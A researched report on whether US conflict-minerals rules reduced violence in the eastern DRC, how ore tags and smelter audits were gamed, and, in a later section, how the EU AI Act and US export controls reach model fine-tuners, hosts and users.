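GAO's answer on the ban and the boycott is reasonable for judging the whole policy, but it doesn't show that requiring companies to file reports did any harm. GAO also softened its wording in response, and now writes that the rule "was associated with" the spread of violence.

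Academic studies mostly agree with GAO. Parker and Vadheim (2017) studied the period before 2013 and found that after the law, armed groups looted civilians more often and battles shifted towards gold areas. One explanation is that a militia that taxes miners has some reason not to take everything they have, and loses that reason when the mine stops bringing in money. Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018) estimated that in territories with an average number of gold mines, battles became 44% more common, looting 51% and violence against civilians 28%. Bloem found that the probability of conflict in the DRC roughly doubled through 2016.

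### The case that armed groups lost ground

Baik and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. They divided Africa into squares, as Binzel and colleagues did for diamonds. They then compared mining areas with other areas from 2010 to 2019, both in countries the rule covers and in countries it doesn't. After the first reports in 2014, the average number of conflicts in the covered mining areas fell by about 35% relative to the rest.

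The disagreement comes largely from the starting point.

| Study | Compares the later period with | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Parker and Vadheim | Before July 2010 | More looting; battles shift towards gold |
| Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt | Before July 2010 | More battles, looting and attacks on civilians in gold areas |
| Bloem | Before July 2010 | Probability of conflict roughly doubles |
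| GAO | Before July 2010 | No overall fall; violence spreads in gold areas |
| Baik and colleagues | 2010 to 2014 | Conflict falls by about 35% in mining areas |

If the boycott pushed violence up after 2010, the later return towards normal would look like a success in a study that starts in 2010. GAO raised this problem and also objected that the 35% figure combines the DRC with its neighbours. The main data cover large industrial mines, whereas armed groups mostly prey on people who dig by hand. The data also don't always separate the four metals from other minerals. The 35% figure is therefore weak evidence that the rule left the region more peaceful than it would have been without the law.

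A second test by Baik and colleagues, which covers only hand-dug mines in the eastern DRC, is more convincing. After 2014, conflict fell significantly in territories with many tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, and there was weak evidence that it rose in territories with many gold mines.

One version of GAO's test points the same way. When it grouped affected areas by their number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, its estimates for those with the fewest and the most mines were 18 and 14 percentage points lower, respectively, than for affected areas with none. The report's text describes these differences as increases, but its table shows them as negative. Combined with a general rise of 11 points in that version, they imply small falls of about 7 and 3 points.

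Other evidence also suggests that armed groups have found these mines harder to exploit. In 2017, the State Department reported that the tracing schemes buyers demanded had reduced armed groups' presence around tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but that conflict around gold mines had not fallen. A 2020 study found that households in areas with such schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers. Armed groups also left some mines after these became industrial sites with guards and police.

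The improvement was fragile. In December 2023, UN experts reported that due diligence had collapsed in one territory of North Kivu province, where armed groups were interfering widely with mining. Interference also remained much more common at gold mines. IPIS found in 2023 that armed groups, army units or criminal networks interfered at 55% of hand-dug gold mines and 35% of other hand-dug mines.

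### Why gold?

Section 1502 requires US-listed jewellers and phone makers to report gold as well as tin. But the law works through buyers who fear bad publicity, and many gold buyers don't. Most gold from the DRC goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where few companies file reports with the SEC. A militia that moved from a tantalum mine to a gold mine could therefore keep selling without a certificate.

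Gold is also easier to smuggle, because a small amount is worth a lot, and it is harder to trace. Miners sell tin, tantalum and tungsten as ore, and the surrounding rock can help identify where it came from. But miners can separate gold from its rock and melt it with gold from elsewhere.

Taxes make smuggling more attractive. The campaign group IMPACT estimated that exporting hand-mined gold legally cost 12% or 19% of its value, depending on the province. UN experts reported that most of this gold is smuggled out through neighbouring countries, usually to Dubai. The US Agency for International Development put the illicit trade at more than a billion dollars a year.

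This is displacement, as in the Central African Republic during the diamond embargo. It is hard to tell how much of the move the US law caused, because gold prices and local wars also affect where armed groups go. The law was probably a cause, since GAO still found the shift after controlling for prices, and three academic studies also found one.

Even a rule that also stopped gold sales would have left armed groups with other income. They tax households and crops, run roadblocks, kidnap people for ransom and sell timber. In 2022, M23 collected an average of $27,000 a month from pedestrians carrying goods through one border crossing into Uganda.

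## How were mineral tags and smelter audits gamed?

The industry set up two controls for tin, tantalum and tungsten, which are easier to trace than gold. Officials attach numbered tags to bags of ore near the mine, and auditors check the smelters that buy the ore. Smugglers appear to have evaded both. Traders have described getting tags for ore from a rebel-held mine, and the eight smelters that handled most of the suspect exports all passed their audits. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and trade records gathered by the campaign group Global Witness, which has not publicly traced any single bag from mine to smelter.

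### Tags at the mine, audits at the smelter

ITSCI, the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative, runs the best-known tagging scheme in the DRC and Rwanda. Tin and tantalum trade associations set it up around 2010, and the SEC's rule then gave buyers a reason to ask for its tags. Government officials put a numbered tag on each bag, and ITSCI compares the tonnage leaving a mine with what that mine could plausibly produce. It also publishes reports of incidents such as misused tags.

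The tag identifies the bag, not the ore inside it, so the scheme depends on an honest official attaching the tag at the right mine.

Auditors check smelters because there are few smelters and because smelting destroys the evidence of where ore came from. Global Witness identified eight smelters that processed most of Rwanda's coltan, the ore of tantalum, between 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one in Kazakhstan and one in Thailand. The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), an industry body, has assessors review each smelter's due diligence, and buyers have come to favour smelters that pass.

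Smelter audits rely partly on the tags. An assessor in China cannot visit every mine, so much of what they check is paperwork that began when someone tagged a bag of minerals in central Africa.

### Early warnings

Global Witness's first long investigation of ITSCI, published in 2022, included field research in the Congolese mining area of Nzibira. It found that up to 90% of the minerals entering the scheme there in early 2021 did not come from approved mines, according to GTR's *Conflict minerals due diligence scheme failing in Africa, group warns*. The investigation also documented similar problems at ten other places. The 90% figure is the worst case for one area in one quarter, so it does not show how much of all tagged ore was illegitimate.

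Unnamed sources also alleged that ITSCI's field staff helped launder minerals and sometimes took a cut. ITSCI replied that it did not tolerate laundering and that Global Witness had not submitted its evidence through the scheme's whistleblowing channel. It also said it had punished staff when it confirmed malpractice, which implies that some had broken the rules.

Global Witness also objected that the trade associations running the scheme represented many of the ore's main buyers. ITSCI moved to a separate non-profit organisation in May 2026.

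### How Congolese ore became Rwandan

The rebel group M23 captured the coltan mines near Rubaya, in the eastern DRC, in April 2024. The mines supply about 15% of the world's tantalum. UN experts estimated that M23 earned at least $800,000 a month by taxing the production and trade of 120 tonnes of coltan (Swissinfo). ITSCI had stopped tagging at Rubaya in December 2023, so nobody could properly tag the ore there. Traders took it to Rwanda, where tagging continued.

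Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan* (2026) gives the fullest account of how smuggled coltan was tagged, drawing on customs data and interviews with more than 70 people. Four traders who sold smuggled Rubaya coltan to ITSCI members said it received ITSCI tags. One said the exporter attached the tags in Kigali, Rwanda's capital, "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Officials of Rwanda's mining board are supposed to do the tagging, but in at least two cases the buyers did it themselves. Another smuggler said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed. A trader reported receiving tags in a town on the Congolese side of the border.

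ITSCI (2026) denies that officials get unlimited tags. It says it distributes them every two weeks, based on each mine's plausible production. It has heard that other schemes' tags may be available without limit. In 2025, it recorded 184 incidents of implausible production or misused tags, 44 of them high risk.

The traders' accounts are more credible because they were admitting to smuggling, and the accounts broadly agree. But the traders are anonymous, so nobody else can question them, and some might exaggerate or want to harm a rival. Their accounts are good evidence that smugglers could get tags, but not of how much ore they tagged.

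The evidence against individual exporters varies in strength. Global Witness found that seven companies exported almost 85% of Rwanda's coltan, and that at least five of them had bought ore from Rubaya. The case against Boss Mining Solution is among the stronger ones, because UN experts and a trader interviewed by Global Witness both said that it bought Rubaya coltan. Eddy Habimana, who runs the company, denied this to Reuters, according to Miningmx's *UN names Rwandan firm in Congo mineral trafficking*. Sunrise Metal Company offered to buy ore from a researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya and to help get it across the border. The offer shows that Sunrise was willing to buy Rubaya ore but does not prove that it bought any. Sunrise did not reply to Global Witness.

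### Do the tonnages fit?

Trade figures offer a partial check on the traders' accounts. The table gives Rwanda's coltan exports in tonnes.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports with ITSCI tags | 2,021 | 2,354 | 2,038 |
| Official exports, as given by Global Witness | 2,070 | 2,384 | 2,743 |
| Imports from Rwanda recorded by other countries | – | About 2,900 | 3,264 |

In 2023 and 2024, nearly all of Rwanda's official exports had ITSCI tags. If a substantial amount of smuggled ore left the country through official channels in those years, most of it must have had ITSCI tags too.

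ITSCI points out that tagged exports rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. UN experts estimated that smugglers were bringing in more than 120 tonnes a month after M23 took the mines, which would be about 960 tonnes from May to December. Global Witness replies that smuggling was already high before then, so some of the new ore may have replaced older smuggled ore. Some smuggled ore may also have left Rwanda unrecorded, since other countries' imports exceeded Rwanda's official exports by about 500 tonnes. Shipping delays and errors in trade statistics could also explain part of that gap.

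The figures are therefore consistent with the traders' accounts but don't prove them. ITSCI could settle much of the argument by publishing how much ore it tagged from each mine. It refused to give Global Witness this data, citing confidentiality, and says the OECD's guidance on responsible sourcing, the international standard it follows, protects commercial information.

In 2025, however, ITSCI's share of the exports fell while the total rose, and UN experts reported in July that smuggling had reached unprecedented levels. ITSCI (2026) calculates that it covered only about half of Rwanda's official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore in 2025, and argues that the growth must have come from companies outside its scheme. Its figures imply official coltan exports of about 2,600 tonnes, slightly below the total in the table, but the conclusion is the same.

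Mining Weekly's *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at unprecedented levels, UN says* (2025) reports that UN experts accused Rwandan authorities of inflating domestic production to disguise smuggled exports. Rwanda's development board had declared 8,000 to 9,000 tonnes a year of the three ores, a figure contradicted by the national statistics institute, independent geologists and ITSCI's records. Government spokesperson Yolande Makolo replied that Rwanda has a regulated mining sector, with investment in processing. ITSCI also denies that smuggling accounts for all of Rwanda's growth, saying that companies have opened and expanded mines there.

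Both could be true, and the more ore Rwanda mines itself, the easier it is to hide ore from elsewhere. Smugglers often mix Congolese ore with Rwandan ore, much as a diamond dealer can slip illegal stones into a parcel with a mixed-origin certificate.

### Changing schemes

ITSCI did suspend some exporters from using its tags, but they could still use another scheme's. Better Mining, a rival tagging scheme run by the consultancy SLR, expanded in Rwanda in 2025 and took on companies that ITSCI later suspended.

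| Exporter | ITSCI suspended it in | What else happened, according to Global Witness |
|---|---|---|
| African Panther Resources | March 2025 | ITSCI lifted the suspension after three months; a trader reported selling it Rubaya coltan after the suspension |
| Sunrise Metal Company | April 2025 | It applied to join Better Mining; a new company began supplying three of its customers |
| Space Mining | October 2025 | It had been working with Better Mining since March |
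| Philbert Trading Minerals | November 2025 | It began working with Better Mining the same month |

African Panther has previously denied buying conflict coltan. Space Mining and Philbert did not reply to Global Witness.

The new company, Better Off Equipment & Solutions, began exporting coltan just as Sunrise stopped. It sold to three of Sunrise's former customers, and the two companies give the same address in their corporate documents. It also started working with Better Mining that April. Global Witness infers that it took over Sunrise's business. Neither company replied.

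This part of the case relies on trade data and company records, so others can check it more easily than an anonymous interview. But the records show only that the companies were probably connected, not where the new company's ore came from.

Better Mining denies having tagged conflict coltan. It says it screens companies, monitors them on the ground, controls its tags and has outside audits. It also says Global Witness gave it no proof that such ore had entered its system. It had not decided whether to admit Sunrise and had given Sunrise no tags. But traders told Global Witness that they sold Rubaya coltan to Space Mining and Philbert while those companies were working with Better Mining.

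In Rwanda, competition between schemes seems to have given suspended exporters another scheme to join. An exporter loses little by leaving a strict scheme if its customers accept the tags of a more lenient one. Competition could have raised standards if exporters had needed the strictest scheme to sell their ore.

A mine can also get extra tags by joining two schemes. If a mine produces 10 tonnes of ore a month, and each scheme checks it separately and supplies enough tags for 10 tonnes, the mine can tag its own ore and have tags left for another 10 tonnes from anywhere. ITSCI says that in 2025 it stopped supplying several companies that used more than one scheme until they agreed on suitable controls.

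Buyers can also replace a suspended supplier quickly. Traxys, a large commodities trader based in Luxembourg, received its last shipment from African Panther five days after the suspension. Customs data show that Traxys bought from two other Rwandan companies within about six weeks. A representative of one of them, Rani Mining, offered to buy coltan from a Global Witness researcher posing as a trader from Rubaya. Traxys told Global Witness that it had signed contracts with both companies before the suspension, that its ore came from specific Rwandan mines, and that it stopped buying tantalum ore from Rwanda in May 2025.

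ITSCI complains that Global Witness scrutinised it more closely than its rivals. The complaint is partly fair, because ITSCI publishes its incidents and suspensions, and Global Witness used them as evidence. Better Mining publishes neither its members nor the risks it finds, so critics have less evidence about it. A scheme can therefore look worse because it is more open, which gives other schemes a reason not to disclose their problems.

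### What an auditor can't see

When a smelter buys from a high-risk area, RMI requires it to assess whether the mines could have produced the ore it bought, and assessors review the result. But the assessors usually don't know how much other smelters bought from the same mines.

Suppose a mine can produce 20 tonnes a year, and four smelters each buy 15 tonnes in one year with papers naming that mine. Each smelter's assessor sees 15 tonnes, which is within the mine's capacity, and finds nothing wrong. Together the smelters have bought 60 tonnes, so at least 40 came from somewhere else. Even careful assessors could miss this unless someone added up each mine's sales across all its buyers.

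RMI assessed all eight smelters of Rwandan coltan in 2024 and 2025, and all passed. Seven of the audits covered at least part of the period after M23 captured the Rubaya mines. Global Witness thinks at least four of the smelters probably processed Rubaya coltan. It also found that the audit reports for two smelters indicated no purchases from high-risk areas, although trade data suggested that both had bought Rwandan coltan during the period assessed.

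Global Witness mostly used customs data to match exporters to smelters, and relied on the traders' statements as evidence that the exporters bought from Rubaya. This shows that suspect exporters supplied the smelters, but not that a given shipment contained Rubaya ore, since the same exporters probably sold Rwandan ore as well. ITSCI points out that Global Witness did not identify any specific shipment that had financed conflict. Three of the Chinese smelters denied buying conflict coltan. Ulba, the Kazakh smelter, confirmed buying from a Hong Kong trader that the United States later placed under sanctions, but denied that the ore had any link to the conflict.

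RMI (2026) argues that isolated shipping records cannot reliably show where ore came from or when it was mined, and do not account for time in transport, customs or storage. It told Global Witness of at least one shipment that spent a year or more in a warehouse before reaching the smelter, but declined to identify the shipment. An audit in 2025 may therefore have covered ore mined before M23 took Rubaya, and some of the shipments in the trade data may not be reviewed until 2026.

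This is a reasonable answer to the charge that particular audits missed particular shipments, but it does not address the example of the four smelters, where each smelter's assessors see only part of a mine's sales. RMI says its assessors review hundreds or thousands of transactions for some smelters, from the mine onwards, but even a perfect review of one smelter covers only that smelter's purchases. RMI says it has begun to discuss how it could use wider trade data.

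### What a pass means

ITSCI and RMI both say they do not certify minerals as conflict-free. ITSCI describes its tags as a tool to help companies do their own due diligence. RMI's standard for tin and tantalum smelters, which ITSCI quotes, includes a disclaimer that the audit does not "determine that material at the auditee is conflict-free". On this view, a smelter can pass the audit honestly and still process some conflict coltan, because the audit covers its procedures.

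Buyers often read more into a passed audit than it shows. When Global Witness asked Samsung about one of the Chinese smelters, Samsung replied that it had no concerns and referred to the smelter's RMI audit. Ericsson also noted that the smelters had passed, but said it would review the cases. Each company can rely on the one before it, even though nobody in the chain has promised that the metal is clean.

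The EU has since given the audits legal weight by recognising RMI's programme under its conflict-minerals law in October 2025. According to the European Commission's *First supply chain due diligence scheme recognised under Conflict Minerals Regulation* (2025), recognition should reduce the administrative burden on importers. Global Witness says the decision lets importers rely on the programme to show that they meet their obligations. The Commission limits recognition to smelters and refiners that import minerals into the EU themselves, so an importer of finished metal does not qualify.

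RMI has had its own doubts about the tags. In July 2024, it declined to recognise ITSCI as a due diligence scheme and put off any decision for at least a year, saying that ITSCI had not answered its questions about how it was managing the escalating conflict. Metalnomist's *ITSCI calls on RMI to clarify* (2024) reports ITSCI's reply that RMI's own recognition process needed clarifying. ITSCI says that it had paused the process itself in December 2023. In February 2025, RMI (2025) warned that sourcing the minerals responsibly from the eastern DRC and its neighbours, including Rwanda, had become "extremely challenging". Yet all eight smelters, which were ITSCI members, passed their audits.

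Apple told Global Witness that it had instructed its suppliers to make their smelters stop buying the three metals and gold from the DRC and Rwanda, because it was concerned that industry certification was no longer adequate. It did not explain how it could be sure of avoiding Congolese tantalum when smelters usually mix ore from different places.

Global Witness wants other companies to stop buying coltan from Rwanda until M23 leaves Rubaya, unless they check the ore's origin and grade themselves before export. ITSCI calls this a blanket withdrawal that would hurt mining communities, and the earlier boycott of the region did cut miners' incomes. The proposal is not quite a blanket ban, because it exempts buyers who do these checks, but few manufacturers could do them, so most would probably stop buying from Rwanda.

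### The test that Rwanda refused

German government scientists developed the analytical fingerprint, a way to check ore without trusting its tag. Ore from different deposits contains different proportions of other elements, so a laboratory can compare a sample from a bag with reference samples from known mines. If the tag names a Rwandan mine but the ore resembles Rubaya's, the tag is probably false. The test only works before smelting, which changes the ore's composition.

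According to Global Witness, the tool cost millions of dollars to develop and nobody has ever used it for its intended purpose. Rwanda repeatedly refused to apply it and questioned its reliability. Global Witness says that specialists broadly accept it as precise, and cites published research on the method. The account of Rwanda's refusal comes from one unnamed expert involved in the matter, so it is weaker evidence than the account of the tags, which has several witnesses. UN experts separately reported that Rwanda opposed a regional inquiry into smuggling from the DRC.

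The fingerprint needed the cooperation of Rwanda's government. The government's doubts about reliability could be sincere, since a wrong result might block a legitimate export. But it also taxes mineral exports at 5%, and coltan is among its largest earners, so a test that exposed smuggled ore would reduce its revenue and contradict its denials.

Some companies cite similar tests in their own defence. Halcyon, a trader in the United Arab Emirates, referred to "geo-fingerprinting" when it denied buying Rubaya coltan in 2023, and Traxys said its Rwandan ore differed in composition from Congolese ore. Such tests could be good evidence, but outsiders would need to see the results and know who took the samples.

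Exporters usually have a laboratory measure how much tantalum their ore contains, and these routine results might have raised questions. Global Witness saw one result, from the testing company Alex Stewart International, of more than 41%, far higher than is typical for Rwandan coltan. The company declined to comment. A high grade does not prove that ore came from Rubaya, but it is an easily spotted reason to look more closely.

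### Peaceful mines and hidden income

Mine inspections can also mislead. Governments in the region run a separate certification scheme in which inspectors visit mines and look for signs that armed groups profit from them. In *Can Audits Shift the Battleground*, a paper on the programme for the American Economic Association's January 2025 meeting, Chang and Christensen (2024) studied what happened around gold mines in the eastern DRC after an inspection. They argue that armed groups respond by making the mines look peaceful.

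Inspectors examine the site, read its records and interview people there. They can detect a militia that loots a mine more easily than one that keeps order and collects a regular tax. A mine that passes inspection can sell its gold legally at a better price, so a group that taxes the mine also gains, as long as inspectors don't notice.

Chang and Christensen describe the group's choice with a simple model. Rearranged, the value of a mine to the group is

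V = τu × [(1 − α) + pα(1 − r(c))] − c

Here u is the mine's yearly revenue if it sells legally, τ is the share the group takes, α is the discount on smuggled gold, and p is the chance of an inspection in a given year. The group spends c on keeping order, and r(c) is the chance that inspectors detect it, which falls as c rises.

Suppose a mine would earn $100,000 a year from legal sales, an armed group takes 20%, and smuggled gold sells for 25% less. The group gains an extra $5,000 a year if the gold is sold legally. Inspectors make first visits to only about 2% of mines a year, so before that visit, hiding its involvement is worth at most $100 a year to the group. Afterwards, inspectors are due back at least annually, and hiding it is worth up to $5,000 a year. The model therefore predicts that the group will spend more on keeping the inspected mine quiet. If it has a limited number of fighters,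 it may move them from other places, where violence would then rise.

The data cover 1,481 gold mines from 2004 to 2023, about 100 of which were first inspected between 2011 and 2019. All had at least one recorded conflict nearby during the period. Chang and Christensen compared the chance of conflict near inspected and uninspected mines in the same territory and year, allowing for permanent differences between mines.

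| Distance from the inspected mine | Change in the yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| 0–10 km | −8.4 percentage points |
| 10–25 km | About zero |
| 25–50 km | +1.9 points (not statistically significant) |
| 50–75 km | +5.1 points |
| 0–75 km overall | About zero |

The fall in conflict near the mines is large, given that 27.1% of all the mines had a conflict within 10 kilometres in an average year. The fall grew to about 13 percentage points after three years. Only violence involving armed groups fell, while protests and riots did not. Deaths near the mines also fell, and deaths are harder to hide than minor clashes.

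The evidence that violence simply moved is weaker. In an average year, 82% of the mines already had a conflict between 50 and 75 kilometres away, so the chance of any conflict within 75 kilometres had little room to rise. A result near zero is therefore less informative than it seems. Deaths are a better measure for the wider area. They did not clearly change overall, but the increases farther from the mines were not statistically significant. Territories with more certified mines did not become more peaceful either.

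Officials also tended to inspect mines in provinces where violence had recently fallen, though Chang and Christensen found no sign that they chose individual mines this way. The comparison within territories should remove most of the effect of choosing provinces.

The study did not observe the hidden income, but used a model to infer it from a fall in violence near inspected mines and a rise farther away. Armed groups might instead have left the inspected mines and fought elsewhere, in which case certification would have reduced their income from those mines. An earlier survey cited in the paper found armed groups at 10% of certified mines and 40% of uncertified ones. Either explanation fits this result, because a survey would miss armed groups that hid well.

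The results may not apply to ITSCI's mines. Chang and Christensen studied gold mines to avoid confusing the effects of the government scheme with those of the older tagging schemes. When they repeated the test on mines for the other three metals, the pattern was similar but weaker and not statistically significant. Violence near those mines was already changing before the inspections.

They also tested whether violence rose in gold areas when Congress passed its conflict-minerals law in 2010, as several earlier studies had found. They compared villages near gold-bearing rock with other villages in the same territory and found no significant change. This weakens the case that the law pushed armed groups towards gold but does not refute it, because the earlier studies compared whole territories, and a comparison within each territory cannot detect violence that rose across all of it.

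## Can public law reach where a licence does not?

Public law can reach people a licence does not, but only for the uses that a government chooses to regulate, and it controls chips and finished products more effectively than published model files. A statute binds Fir, the drone manufacturer, even if Fir has agreed to no licence and has never heard of Alder. It can require Damson, the hosting company, to keep records that Alder has no right to see, and penalise Damson for supplying a customer it should have refused. But a statute does not enforce Alder's licence, so if the law lets Fir choose targets with AI, Alder's ban on doing so is still only a private term.

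The EU's AI Act and US export controls are the most developed laws that deal with the firms between a supplier and a user.

### What a developer must tell the next firm

The AI Act distinguishes a general-purpose model, such as Alder-1, from an AI system, which is a usable product built on a model. A company that develops a model and offers it in the EU is the model's "provider". Under Article 53, it must give documentation to firms that want to build the model into their own systems. The documentation must describe the model's abilities, limits, design, size and training data, set out what a firm needs to integrate it, and include the licence and any acceptable use policy.

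This could restore some of the notices that fine-tuners drop, but only for firms that know whose model they are using. A firm that buys Cedar's version from Damson has no reason to ask Alder for anything. Article 53 also doesn't require the firm to obey Alder's policy or pass it on.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to delay the rules for high-risk systems. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes, none of them to the duties of model providers. The main dates are now:

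| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission fines for model providers, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that make sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for models already on the market before August 2025 |
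| 2 December 2027 | Rules for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws cover |

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Cedar's changes could matter more to users than anything Alder did, so the Act needs a rule for when Cedar takes on duties of its own. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original (European Commission, 2025). According to the law firm Freshfields, if they don't know that figure and can't estimate it, they use a third of 10²⁵ operations as the threshold for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ for others.

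A common approximation for the computing power needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

If Alder-1 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10²⁴. If Cedar's aerial photographs amount to 100 million tokens and Cedar trains on them three times, it uses about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations. It would have to use roughly 17,000 times as many to become a provider. Quantising and merging take even less computation.

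Cursor's Composer 2 is a rare product that probably exceeds the threshold. Cursor says the training it did itself used about three times as much computing power as training the Kimi base model, which would be about nine times the threshold if the Commission counts all of it.

Even then, the new provider's duties cover only the modification, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* presents the high threshold as support for innovation, because it spares most fine-tuners. But the threshold is based on computing power, which is a poor guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, since a little fine-tuning can remove its refusals.

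A licence term can also move a model provider's duties to another firm. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original developer keeps these duties when another firm builds its model into a product for the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution there. If it has, the firm that brings the product to the EU becomes the model's provider. Meta's refusal to license Llama 4's multimodal models to Europeans might not count as such an exclusion, because Meta still lets them use finished products that contain those models.

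### Use conditions and the open-source exemption

The Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from giving documentation to downstream firms and preparing technical files for regulators. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk.

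Some use conditions disqualify a release from this exemption. The European Commission judges each licence by whether it lets people freely access, use, modify and distribute the model.

| Licence term | Does the release stay exempt? |
|---|---|
| Credit to the developer | Yes |
| Derivatives must carry the same or a similar licence | Yes |
| Research or non-commercial use only | No |
| Limits that start above a certain number of users | No |
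| Separate licence for particular commercial uses | No |
| Ban on uses that seriously threaten safety, security or fundamental rights | It can, if the ban is proportionate and does not discriminate |

Meta's threshold of 700 million users would therefore disqualify Llama 4 from the exemption, and the separate agreement that Moonshot requires from large hosts almost certainly disqualifies Kimi K3. Alder's military ban might pass as a safety restriction, but Alder would lose the exemption anyway because it also makes large hosts sign a separate agreement. The long lists in the older Gemma terms and the RAIL licences are harder to judge because they mix serious dangers with milder misconduct.

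Losing the exemption is not a severe penalty. Alder would have to write documents, but it could reuse them for every customer. The licence makes no difference for the largest models, because their developers must provide the documents anyway.

### Rules about the use itself

The documentation duties concern models. Other parts of the Act depend on what someone does with a system, so they are closer to a use condition.

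The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the newest ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026. It prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A company may not offer a system made for this purpose, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and can foreseeably generate such material without "significant technical modification". Users may not use any system to generate it, regardless of who made the system or what its licence allows.

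The amendment's preamble includes usage restrictions among the possible safeguards, along with filters and training the model to refuse. A licence term could therefore help a developer show that it complied with the law, though probably not on its own. For open-source releases, the preamble calls only for corrections that are reasonable given how the developer distributed the system.

The bans may not cover Cedar. They apply to AI systems, and under the Act a model is not a system until someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. If Cedar strips the safeguards from an image model and uploads only the weights, it is arguable whether Cedar has offered a system. The bans would clearly cover Elm if it built a website around those weights.

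The Act imposes duties on high-risk uses instead of banning them. Suppose Elm sells a general assistant and an employer adapts it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and from December 2027 it will have to manage the risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight. Elm must give the employer documentation and technical access, unless Elm has clearly specified that nobody may turn its assistant into a high-risk system. This exception gives Elm a reason to ban high-risk uses in its terms even if it never intends to enforce the ban.

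Article 25 may also lead to contracts where none existed. The provider of a high-risk system and whoever supplies its AI model must agree in writing on what information and help the supplier will give. The exemption for suppliers of free open-source tools does not cover general-purpose models. A hiring company that found Cedar's model on Birch would need an agreement with someone, and might trace the model back to Alder to get one.

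None of this applies to Fir if it builds targeting systems purely for armies, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU has regulated many of the uses that model licences forbid, but not the military use that concerns Alder.

### How export controls follow a good

US export controls cover military uses and were designed for goods that pass through many parties. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need a licence (here, a government permit). The requirement can depend on the destination, the recipient or the intended use. It applies to the first export from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

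A Japanese dealer that buys American servers may need a US permit to resell them, even though it made no promise to the US government or the manufacturer. Unlike Lexmark's patent rights in its cartridges, export controls still apply after any number of sales. They can also cover goods made abroad with American technology.

Most of the rules about use depend on "knowledge". US regulations define this to include awareness that something is highly probable, which officials can infer from a deliberate failure to ask. An honest dealer who saw no warning signs is in a much better position than one who avoided the question. Violations can bring civil fines of twice the value of the deal, and wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

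### The withdrawn control on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS extended this system to model weights through what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the rule, which mainly set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips but also created a category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights to most countries would have needed a permit, with wide exceptions for companies from the United States and close allies.

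The rule did not cover published weights, or closed models weaker than the best published ones. A permit requirement achieves little if the buyer can download an equally good model. The rule therefore applied only to weights that their owners already had strong commercial reasons to guard, and would not have helped a developer like Alder.

Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) reports that BIS also warned cloud companies that they could be guilty of aiding a violation if a foreign customer trains a model on their American servers and then takes the weights abroad without a permit. BIS said the companies should ask whether the customer plans to export the model.

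Industry opposition focused on the chip controls. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) objected that the rule imposed licensing and country quotas on many mainstream products, whatever their use. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally removed most of it on 19 November 2026, including category 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nobody enforced the control on weights, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked.

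BIS has not replaced it with another category for weights. The closest equivalent is a condition on some chip sales to China. Since January 2026, BIS has considered permits for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* reports that exporters must have safeguards covering customer identity and remote access. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, these safeguards include limits on transferring model weights. Unpublished weights are probably still subject to the general rules on embargoed countries, blacklisted companies and weapons programmes.

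### Reaching a user through the host

The November 2026 rule that removed 4E091 also created a control on hosts. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that selling remote computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could therefore rent one in another country.

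Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a permit to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain customers. These are companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or one of the more than 20 countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

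Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An H200 chip is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold. Sites that work together as one system count as one data centre.

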